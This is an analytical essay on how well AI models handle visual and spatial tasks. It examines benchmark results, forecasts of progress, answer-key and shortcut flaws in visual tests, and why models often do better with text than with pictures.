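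In the final version, a model has to compare a photograph of deliberately misassembled furniture with the manual and identify the error. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the error might be a bracket facing the wrong way or a panel installed out of sequence. The best model available in November 2025 got 28% right, and GPT-6 Astra got about 80%.

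The test used only 60 photographs, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a machine-written Chinese news item. A score of 80% is therefore 48 photographs, and 28% is about 17. With so few, chance alone could move either score by about ten points in either direction, but it could not produce the rise of 52 points, or about five points a month. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, also describes the models as having become much better at this task.

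These results are good evidence against the common suspicion that developers train their models on the questions. Every model tested existed before Epoch AI published the results on 23 September 2026, so none could have been trained on the photographs unless they had been public earlier. Developers may have trained their models on other manuals and furniture, but a model that can then find mistakes in different furniture has learned something general.

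The score is harder to reconcile with *Same Space or Not*, where GPT-6 Astra Pro found the view with a rotated object only 7% of the time. A backwards bracket is also a rotated object. One likely reason for the difference is the manual, which shows what the finished piece should look like. GPT-6 Astra Pro also did much better on several other kinds of change when Cao and colleagues replaced a misleading view with a clear frontal one. If so, the furniture test shows rapid progress at comparing a photograph with a good reference, but it is weaker evidence of progress at imagining a scene from a new angle. The models that scored low on Flat-Pack Bench are about the same age as the one that scored 28% on the furniture test.

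Speed also matters in practice. DoNews reports that GPT-6 Astra was the fastest model tested, with a median time of about three minutes. That is fine for checking a finished shelf, but gen-ai.news reports that Epoch AI considers it too slow for help during assembly. DoNews also puts Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, about seven months behind the leaders.

### What Khoja and Hiscott predicted

A forecast made before these results tests the "ordinary gap" view better than an explanation made afterwards. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025) contains such a forecast. It uses a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities, including visual processing. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

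They then sort the advances still needed into three sizes: "business-as-usual" work, which is incremental research and engineering; a "standard breakthrough", such as the first reasoning models in 2024; and a "paradigm shift", such as the pretrained transformer. They think long-term learning needs a standard breakthrough, but they expect business as usual to be enough for vision.

Those who expect scaling and engineering to close the gap mainly cite the trend. They compare earlier models to a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, which is long enough to recognise a scene but too short to count objects or rotate a shape mentally. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning from Apple, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. The human average is 88.9%, so models closed 60% of the gap in 15 months, or 1.8 points a month. At that pace, they would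 have closed the rest by June 2026. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the human average.

Another reason is that models seem to struggle with perception rather than reasoning. On Raven's matrices, a type of visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text descriptions. If the reasoning already works, the argument goes, developers only need to improve perception.

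Khoja and Hiscott support this with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids. When an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, the models' scores fell sharply, though a person would hardly notice the difference. But this is weaker evidence about vision than they suggest. As they acknowledge, a larger grid also gives a model a longer input to process, so the drop could come from input length as much as from poor vision.

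ARC-AGI is now in its third version, the puzzle games that GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved with one harness. ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. It did so by writing down the rules of each game in logical form and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the state. This is a large advance on the models Khoja and Hiscott wrote about. A model can also get around poor vision this way, because once it has turned a game into symbols, it can do the rest in text.

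The essay's prediction of rapid progress has held up well so far. In the year after it, models went from 28% to 80% on the furniture test, and in under six months they closed the whole measured gap on the floor plan test. Neither test existed in its published form when the essay was written, so the examples couldn't have been picked to suit the forecast.

The forecast has less support for intuitive physics. In IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, models watch a video and judge whether it is physically possible. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, think this ability may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, and that big gains from ordinary engineering would not surprise them. This is a guess, since scores on the test showed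 no upward trend at the time. Tests with floor plans and shelves don't help settle the question, because nothing in them moves.

The scores also can't show whether the progress was "ordinary". If Google added a large amount of spatial training data for Gemini 4 Carbon, Khoja and Hiscott would call that ordinary, while others would call it a new training recipe. The scores do count against the stronger claim that models of this general kind can't get much better at spatial tasks.

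Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the AGI scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. However, these dates are a poor test of the claim about vision, because the score also depends on long-term learning. If no model passes 95% by the end of 2028, weak long-term learning could easily be the reason.

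### Why new tests keep finding a gap

One could object that the gap reopens whenever someone writes a new test. Models catch up on floor plans, then are 40 points behind again on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Epoch AI's essay on benchmarks gives this objection some support. It describes visual and spatial reasoning as improving rapidly, but from a lower base than reasoning in text, and says it is still comparatively easy to create meaningful new tests that use pictures.

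The same model can come much closer to human performance on one test than on another. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544 on floor plans, or 93% of the human score, but 55.4% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, or 60% of the human score. The two scales aren't equivalent, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Google's improvements between Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 4 did not bring the model level with people on visual tasks in general.

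But new tests would keep finding gaps even if models were improving steadily at everything, because test designers look for questions that models fail. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) make the related point in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often calibrate tests to show progress over past models, not to compare models with people. A gap on the newest test is therefore little evidence of whether weaknesses are becoming rarer.

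A more useful measure would be how hard designers have to search for questions that models fail. If they can still write a few dozen everyday questions and the best model fails half of them, models lack something broad. If they have to write thousands and keep only the few that models fail, the weaknesses have become rare. *Humanity's First Exam* is already close to the second case for its kind of question, since the best models get nearly all of it right even though at least one earlier model had failed each question. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is closer to the first case, because its reviewers removed questions for poor quality or ambiguity.

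The floor plan and furniture gaps have shrunk within months. A gap that stayed open for years while others closed would suggest a fundamental limit. It is too early to tell whether the gaps on the newest tests will last, since most of those scores come from a single generation of models.

### Real improvement or practice for the test

A rising score can mean that models have become better at seeing, or that developers have trained them for the test. Hong and colleagues compare the second case to a school that teaches its pupils to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Their marks go up, but the pupils may have learned little that is useful elsewhere. A model can also reach a good score without using the picture much.

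Dates help to separate these. A model that was finished before a test became public can't have trained on its questions. Such training therefore can't explain any of the rise on the furniture test, as long as the photographs stayed private. For Blueprint-Bench 2, this rules it out only up to May, when scores already ranged from the random baseline to GPT-5.5's 0.362. Developers of later models knew the format and could have trained them on other flats. That training might teach a general skill, or it might mainly teach what flats tend to look like. A model that places the bathroom off the hall by default will often be right without having worked it out from the photographs.

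Tasks without a leaderboard are useful tests because developers have less reason to train for them. In one such task, described in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Gallagher (2026), who has a background as an architect, gave 13 models the same sketches of a simple house and had each produce a set of construction drawings. The best models of spring 2026 produced only crude, cartoonish drawings. By autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 could produce drawings good enough for a building permit, at least for simple buildings and with skilled guidance.

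One person, who knew how to prompt the models, judged these drawings, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled test. But they come from real work, and they agree with the floor plan results, where Anthropic's best score doubled between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both tasks produce building plans, so the improvements may come from the same new training. Improvement on a less similar task, such as judging which way a flag is blowing, would be stronger evidence of a general gain in spatial skill.

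The most direct check is a new test of the same skill. After the release of Gemini 4 Carbon, Andon Labs could photograph 50 new flats in a country where flats have unusual layouts, and test both the model and people on them. It could also count mirrored plans as wrong and score the sizes of the rooms. If the model still matched people, it would be hard to attribute its success to practice. If only the model's score fell, it had probably learned about familiar flats or what the old scoring rewarded.

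## Do high scores show that a model used the picture?

A high score on a visual test doesn't by itself show that the model used the picture. On six widely used tests, the leading models of late 2025 kept most of their scores when researchers removed the pictures. Other tests, including *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, do require the picture. Faulty tests can also underrate models, because a wrong answer key or a rigid format penalises a model that interpreted the picture correctly.

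### How to answer without looking

Models can answer some visual questions from general knowledge or arithmetic, without the picture. *DatBench* (2026), an audit of 33 sets of visual questions by the company DatologyAI, gives the examples of how many stages a mosquito develops in (four) and what color a toilet is (white, which a model can guess). A model can also calculate how many times Mary wrote the digit 2 when she wrote out the numbers from 1 to 30 (13 times).

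The answer options can also give the answer away. If a test designer makes wrong options by moving the right number up and down, the right one will tend to be in the middle. Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *ReSTI*, looked for such clues in STI-Bench, a test of measurement in video with five options per question. On 1,129 questions with numerical options, always picking the middle number, which requires neither the video nor the question, scored 46.9%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

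The way designers generate a test can also give models clues to the answers. VSI-Bench asks about videos of rooms, and software produced most of its questions by filling in templates with data from three-dimensional scans. The counting questions leave out objects that appear only once, and rooms rarely contain many of the same object, so the answer is 2 more than half the time. A model that always guesses 2 would get those questions right without using the video.

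Guessing a room's size works in a similar way. VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numerical answers. An estimate ŷ of a true value y earns a tenth of a point for each θ in 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95 that satisfies

|ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ

Suppose a model answers every room-size question with 20 square metres. If the room is really 25 square metres, the error is 20% and the model gets 0.6 points. It gets 0.5 for a room of 16 square metres and nothing for one of 40. Because most rooms are of ordinary size, the same answer often gets partial credit. According to *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilt VSI-Bench, always giving the most common answer scores 33.1% on the room-size questions. LLaVA-Video-72B, an open model that receives the video, scores 32.7%.

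### What remains without the picture

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching them, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average, when they should have said that there was no picture. When asked for diagnoses from medical images that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro often named serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma, so a user whose upload failed might not realize that the model had no image.

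Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established tests with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average. Those percentages include lucky guesses, so they overstate how much the models could answer from the text alone. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, keeping 63% of its score. Random guessing would score 25% on four-option questions. GPT-5.1 scored 51 points above that with images and 23 points above it without, so it kept about 45% of its above-chance score. That is still a lot for a test whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

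GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess. Telling a model that the image is missing can therefore make a no-image test understate how many questions the model can answer from text.

The same team trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 chest X-ray questions, without the images. On a held-out part of the test, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. So even outscoring experts on a visual test doesn't prove that a model can interpret images.

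Removing every question that some model answers without the image seems an obvious fix, but it can go too far. If M models guess at random among N options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. If the models guessed independently among five options, luck alone would remove 49% of the questions. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, the researchers removed 77%, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because the text of many remaining questions suggests a wrong answer. The researchers warn against treating scores on the remaining questions as absolute measures.

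Choosing questions carefully from the start works better. MMStar consists of 1,500 questions chosen to require the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on it and found that the image did not raise their average accuracy on 20.2% of the questions. However, shuffling the no-image results among the questions gave 17.0% by chance, only 3.2 points lower. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points on the basic version of each question.

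GPT-6 Astra's score on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* drops steeply without the pictures, which is the most relevant result for current models. Guo and colleagues report that without them, it got only 4 of the 522 questions right on all three attempts. Anyone who doubts that models use pictures at all has to explain this drop.

It is harder to show how much of a picture a model needs. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object appears in an image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 75% of the visual tokens lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3%, and cites this as a reason to doubt that the scores reflect vision. But an object such as a dog usually covers many image patches, and the encoder mixes information between them, so the remaining quarter of the tokens may be enough to detect it.

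*ReVSI* uses a more precise control that removes every frame showing the object in question and keeps the other frames of the room, so the correct count is always zero. Another version replaces the whole video with black frames.

| | Correct, object removed | Correct, black video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.5% | 100% |
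| InternVL3.5-38B | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Cambrian-S-7B, fine-tuned on spatial questions | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-VL-32B gets a perfect score on the black-video test, but half the time it counts objects that aren't in the room. A model can therefore detect that a picture is missing and still guess from the surroundings when it has one. These models are all several generations old, so the table is better evidence of the control's value than of how current models perform.

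### VSI-Bench before and after cleaning

A no-image test shows which questions a model can already answer from text alone, but a model could learn more shortcuts by training on similar questions. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore advise designers to look for such shortcuts before releasing a test. The researchers split the questions into five groups, train a text-only model on four groups with the answers, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been used for testing.

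On VSI-Bench, the training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, the same training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. So the shortcuts in VSI-Bench are mostly patterns that a model can learn from other questions, while those in MMMU are mostly general knowledge.

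Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision-language model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions generated in the same way from other rooms. Its spatial reasoning score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the model may have learned little more than typical answers.

They then built a cleaned version by removing 54% of the questions, such as those about objects of a typical size for their kind.

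| LLaVA-Video-7B | VSI-Bench | Cleaned version |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, with video | 36.7% | 31.3% |
| Before fine-tuning, without video | 25.9% | 20.3% |
| After fine-tuning, with video | 57.1% | 48.7% |
| After fine-tuning, without video | 44.7% | 32.0% |

Cleaning widened the gap between the fine-tuned model's scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The model still scores 32.0% without the video, so some shortcuts remain. Cleaning also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the drop in the model's score with the video, from 57.1% to 48.7%, is only a rough measure of how inflated the original score was.

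A model trained on spatial questions can still learn to use the picture. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested models on MindCube, the test of memory for layouts, with and without its images. One model fine-tuned for MindCube scored 51.7% with images and 50.7% without. Their own model, trained on a much wider range of spatial data, fell from 85.6% to 52.5%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 70.9% to 39.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Its drop supports Khoja and Hiscott's use of MindCube as evidence of progress in general-purpose models, at least for models like Gemini 3 Pro.

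### When the test is wrong

The flaws in VSI-Bench raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Its answers came from scans that sometimes missed or mislabelled objects, so a model could count correctly and still be marked wrong. *ReVSI* provides new questions and new hand-made annotations for 381 scenes. On the new benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro's counting score rose from 45.3% to 60.1%, while Qwen3-VL-32B's fell from 74.0% to 46.9%. Qwen was slightly ahead of Gemini overall on VSI-Bench (61.8% against 60.5%) but well behind on *ReVSI* (53.3% against 60.9%). Correct labels explain only part of these changes, because the new questions also have more varied answers.

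VSI-Bench bases its answers on the full videos, but many models receive only 16 to 64 frames, so some questions were about objects that never appeared in the frames the model received.

STI-Bench had worse problems with its answer key. Sun and colleagues found that the key didn't match the test's own recorded details on 1,014 of 2,064 questions. Many answers differed only in rounding or format, but 173 were numerical errors that rounding couldn't explain. In one case, the recorded angle was 8.03 degrees and one option was 8 degrees, but the key gave 0. A mix-up between coordinate systems also put a table more than nine metres from its real position. The team had to exclude 282 questions.

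Other audits found lower but still significant error rates. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one in ten POPE questions has a wrong or ambiguous label. Degtiarev and colleagues flagged 134 MMStar questions (8.9%) on which all readable model answers matched each other but not the answer key. The key may still be right on some of these questions, because models often make the same mistakes. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

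In the *DatBench* audit, DatologyAI had GPT-5.2 check questions that all 27 of its small models had failed. The company discarded 42% of the spatial questions, mainly because the pictures were too blurry or small, and 24.3% of MMMU-Pro. These figures probably overstate how many questions were flawed, since the company deliberately threw out doubtful cases.

Strict formats can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined ST-VQA, a test about text in photographs, and found that 28% to 48% of the answers counted as errors were acceptable. Accepting them would raise scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On DocVQA, which uses scanned documents, the increase would be at most 2.9 points.

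Multiple choice avoids this problem but rewards guessing. When DatologyAI removed the options from AI2D, a test on science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Guessing explains only part of the drop, because open questions are also harder for people, as the human scores on SPATIALAB showed.

Finally, even a well-designed test can understate what current models can do if it is run on old ones. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo and colleagues measured 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly 24 points below GPT-6 Astra, so a paper that tested Sol and not Astra would have understated what OpenAI's models can do.

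### Human baselines and automatic grading

Human baselines often come from very few people. *SenseBench* (2026), a test on satellite and aerial images, had six people answer 5% of its questions. If individual scores typically differ from the average by ten points, the average of six people has a standard error of about four points (10/√6), however many questions each person answers. With twenty people, it would be about two points.

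Ambiguous questions are unlikely to explain much of the gap between people and models. Guo and colleagues asked their twenty annotators how confident they were. The annotators were unsure about only 63 of the 522 questions, and still got 85.7% of those right. The annotators may share a cultural background, though, which matters for questions about what somebody in a picture wants or feels.

Open-ended answers need a grader, usually another model. Guo and colleagues compared graders from three companies and found that they agreed on more than 95% of answers. Agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, but comparisons with people are also encouraging. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), which tests models on manipulated videos, compared the majority verdict of its grading models with that of three people. The verdicts matched on 94.5% of points for one model's answers and 90.7% for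 another's. For the first model, the graders wrongly accepted 4 of 182 points and wrongly rejected 6, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

Grading is much less reliable when the grading model has to judge visual output. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of office work, the grading model's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.79 for text and −0.26 for visual output. The visual result comes from only 24 examples, so the minus sign may be due to chance, but strong agreement is very unlikely. The grader in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* only has to compare texts, which is easier.

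### Controls that make a visual score trustworthy

- **Remove the picture**, preferably without telling the model. Guo and colleagues ran a no-image test, as did the team behind *HumanVQA* (2026), whose models still scored 49% to 60% without the image.
- **Remove the question** and keep the picture and the options. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish-language test, includes this control as well as a no-image one.
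- **Look for patterns in the answers.** Sun and colleagues tried to beat their repaired test using the options alone. On questions about locating objects, their best trick scored 22.6%, close to the 20% expected from chance.
- **Remove only the evidence**, and check that the remaining questions can be answered from the frames the model receives. *ReVSI* does both.
- **Test enough people under the same conditions as the models**, and report how many took part. Guo and colleagues did this with twenty.
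- **Compare the grader with people**, separately for each kind of question. *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of models that operate software, found 88% to 92% agreement overall, with the lowest agreement on questions about icons, layout and images.

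## Why do models often do better with text than with a picture?

Whoever writes a text version of a visual problem has often already recognised the objects and described their arrangement, which leaves less for the model to do. That can't be the only reason, because many models also score lower on an image of a printed problem than on the same problem typed in, even when they can copy out the words correctly. For the best models of 2026, this gap has shrunk to a few points. Models lose more when they have to recognise things in natural pictures, and many do especially badly when a picture contradicts what is normally true.

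### A printed problem instead of a typed one

The cleanest comparison changes only the form of the input. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, printed the problems of MATH-500, a mathematics test, in black on white and gave them to models as images. They also had each model transcribe the image, then gave it its own transcription as text. The total loss splits into two parts:

typed text − image = (typed text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

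The first bracket is what the model loses by misreading. The second is what it loses even though it can read the problem.

| Model | Typed text | Own transcription | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

Misreading barely lowers these models' scores, so nearly all of the loss is in the second bracket. Lau and colleagues add that Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the problem correctly in 92% of the cases where it answered the image wrongly. That is limited evidence, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and gets about a quarter of them wrong even as text. Using images added only about 22 errors in 500 problems.

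The gap also exists in larger and newer models, but it is small on problems that are easy for them. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 95.9% on MATH-500 when the problems were text and 93.8% when they were images. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 82.0% with text to 77.8% with images, and the score of Google's open model Gemma 4 31B fell from 76.1% to 66.0%.

Some models lose far more accuracy when a problem is shown as an image. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of school arithmetic problems as text, 30.7% as images and 94.8% when it worked from its own transcriptions of the images. GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B lost nothing on the same problems. After examining more than 5,000 errors, Sun and colleagues concluded that models do worse with images mainly because they leave out their working. Most of the models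 wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when they received an image, and skipped steps they would have written out for a typed problem.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the arithmetic problems when the image contained both the problem and the instruction, but 4.5% when the instruction was typed and only the problem was in the image. The model had to read the same problems from the image in both cases, so poor perception can't account for the difference.

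Lau and colleagues, however, report that answer length does not explain the gap they measured. Both findings can be true if skipping the reasoning steps causes the huge drops and something else causes the smaller ones. Lau and colleagues gave models the same instruction to reason for every version of a problem, which may have prevented the most extreme drops.

Models sometimes do better with images. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with images of the pages and 51.9% with the text. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have seen many real documents in training but few artificial images of black text on a white canvas. Changing only the font or colours moved scores by up to 38 points, and handwriting lowered them most. In a separate check, two models misread at most about 6% of the handwritten words, and their misreadings did not predict which answers would be wrong.

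### Mazes, maps and pictures in place of words

These experiments test reading, while earlier work compared text with pictures that a model had to interpret. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpatialEval, a test with maps, mazes and grids of animals. Each problem has an image and a text version. The text for a maze marks walls with "#", and the text for a map gives relations such as one shop being southeast of another.

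They compared vision-language models that received the image with the language models they were built from, which received the text. On the grids, the language model Mistral-7B scored 62.1%, while a version of LLaVA built on it scored 47.1%. Most other pairs showed the same pattern on grids and maps. On mazes, most models were close to guessing whichever form they received, so the comparison says little. Among the companies' own models, the results for text and image were:

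| Model | Map, text / image | Maze, text / image | Grid, text / image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.9% / 34.8% | 27.7% / 16.3% | 95.7% / 45.5% |
| GPT-4V | 55.5% / 23.7% | 32.1% / 26.3% | 92.3% / 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.6% / 61.7% | 35.3% / 41.0% | 98.6% / 83.3% |

Wang and colleagues describe text as consistently better, but GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, did as well with images as with text on maps, and better with images on mazes. The comparison also favours text, because when a row of the grid is written as "elephant, cat, giraffe", the animals are already identified and in order.

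A more recent test, *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), measures how much accuracy models lose at this recognition step. It replaces some of the words in questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with pictures. A question about drawing aces from a pack might show a picture of cards in place of the word "cards". All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average. InternVL2-8B lost 47.4 points and Gemini 3 Flash only 4.2. Models trained to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

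As a control, adding blank white images to the original text changed scores by no more than a point, so longer input isn't the cause of the loss. Replacing each word with an image of the printed word lowered scores much less than replacing it with a natural picture, so most of the loss here comes from recognising what the pictures show. Lau and colleagues found the opposite for printed problems.

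Some of the pictures were ambiguous, though. When two people had to choose the intended word from a list, they were right for 92% and 89% of the pictures. The average question has 4.6 pictures, so if mistakes were independent, a person would misidentify at least one in more than a third of the questions, although the rest of the sentence would often make the meaning clear. Gemini 3 Flash's loss also depended on which model filtered the questions. Hua and colleagues first used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the loss rose to 7.7 points when they repeated the filtering with GPT-5-mini.

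These results suggest that the gap has shrunk for the best models. In 2024, GPT-4V lost 26 points on a simple grid of animals, while leading models now lose a few points on much harder questions. The tests differ too much to measure the change exactly. There may also be more than one gap. *SEAM* (2025) compares text with images in chess, chemistry, music and graph theory, where experts use standard notations for both. Hua and colleagues found that eight models' losses on that test had almost no correlation with their losses on TokenSwap (−0.03), although their scores correlated strongly. Eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation between the losses, in either direction.

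### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Pictures that contradict common knowledge are a harder test of whether a model uses what it sees. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues made pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg, such as three-legged birds and five-legged dogs, and asked five leading models of the time to count the legs. The models were right 2.1% of the time, although they had correctly answered every counting question about unaltered pictures. Across seven kinds of picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, 75.7% of their answers were what common knowledge would suggest, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo that had four. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, probably because it made the familiar subjects harder to recognise.

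Newer models still make this mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with a changed number of ears, wheels, legs or other parts. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors the model gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Gemma 4 31B did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6%, ahead of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

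Models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with something removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with something added. The result for added parts looks like an improvement on 2025, when adding a leg fooled nearly every model, but these pictures are different and cover many more subjects.

Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for these tests. Turning it on for four of the open models raised their accuracy by only 3.8 points. The researchers did not test GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, so it is unclear how often the best current models make this mistake with reasoning on.

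The human score of 97.5% also overstates how accurate individuals were, because it is based on the majority answer of 25 people for each picture. If each person were independently right only 70% of the time, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. But people saw each picture for only a few seconds, so individuals would probably also do well with more time.

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that a model with poor counting ability would give a range of wrong numbers, so errors that cluster on the usual number show a bias towards prior knowledge. But weak perception could produce the same cluster. For a picture of a dog, the odds of five legs against four are

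P(5 | picture) / P(4 | picture) = [P(picture | 5) / P(picture | 4)] × [P(5) / P(4)]

If one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, the visual evidence must favour five by more than 10,000 to 1 before five becomes the better answer. A person who clearly sees five legs easily has evidence that strong. A model that can only vaguely detect several legs should answer four, which would be right for nearly every dog picture.

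If a model's visual evidence is good, telling it that some pictures have been altered should therefore help a lot, because the warning makes five legs much more likely in advance. In the experiment, such a warning raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points. Either the evidence is weak, or the models fail to weigh it against their prior knowledge. The second explanation is more likely for legs, because a probe that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of vision encoders was right about them 95% of the time.

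### From assembly drawings to video

Some tasks require a model to match two kinds of picture. IKEA manuals use line drawings without words, and a model that guides somebody through assembly must recognise the same step in a video full of hands, tools and furniture. IKEA-Bench tests this with 1,623 questions about 29 products. In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) kept the video the same but presented the manual either as drawings, as drawings with written descriptions, or as descriptions alone.

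| Task | Guessing | Gemini 3 Flash, drawings only | Effect of adding descriptions | Effect of descriptions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a clip to one of four drawings | 25% | 65.3% | −3.1 | −5.1 |
| Decide whether a clip matches a drawing | 50% | 68.6% | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Find the current step in the manual | 25% | 65.6% | −3.2 | −4.2 |
| Pick the drawing for the next step | 25% | 43.1% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
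| Decide whether two clips show the same step | 50% | 71.1% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Put three drawings in order | 25% | 81.5% | +19.5 | +23.6 |

The last two columns give the average change in points for 17 open models, compared with their scores with drawings alone. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the 19 models tested.

Descriptions helped a great deal when the models only had to understand the manual, and slightly hurt when they had to match it to a clip. If reading the drawings were the main difficulty, replacing them with accurate descriptions should have improved the matching. It didn't, which points to the video. Even Gemini 3 Flash could tell whether two clips showed the same step only 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The wrong options come from neighbouring steps, which show the same parts at a slightly different stage.)

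Liu and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the vision encoder. They tested four models on 113 steps, each shown as a drawing and as a video, and averaged the encoder's output into one list of numbers for the drawing and another for the video. They checked whether steps with similar lists for their drawings also had similar lists for their videos. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same arrangement), the models scored between 0.001 and 0.101, and the connector between the encoder and the language model raised this to 0.235 at most. They conclude that the encoder doesn't put drawings and video into a common form.

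This measure predicts the models' performance poorly, though. Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest similarity, 0.001, but matched 53.1% of the clips to the right drawing, while InternVL3.5-8B had the highest, 0.101, and matched only 39.4%. Averaging a picture into one list of numbers also discards the positions of the parts, which are often the only difference between two steps. The near-zero figures also need checking, because the project's web page, *IKEA-Bench* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026), gives similarities of 0.43 to 0.58 for the same stage.

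They also found that adding descriptions roughly halved the share of attention that Qwen3-VL-8B gave to the drawings. Some drop is inevitable because the text takes up part of the model's total attention, which is fixed, but the model also did slightly worse at matching. GPT-6 Astra scored high on Epoch AI's furniture test, so newer models may also do much better at IKEA-Bench, at least on the parts that do not depend on movement.

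### Does training on one form help with the other?

Training on images may improve spatial reasoning in text. When Wang and colleagues gave vision-language models only the text of the problems, most of them beat the language models they were built from. On the animal grids, LLaVA built on Mistral-7B scored 73.1%, compared with 62.1% for Mistral-7B. But the vision-language models had also received more training in answering questions in general. Testing whether the images caused the improvement would require a comparison model with the same amount of extra training on text alone.

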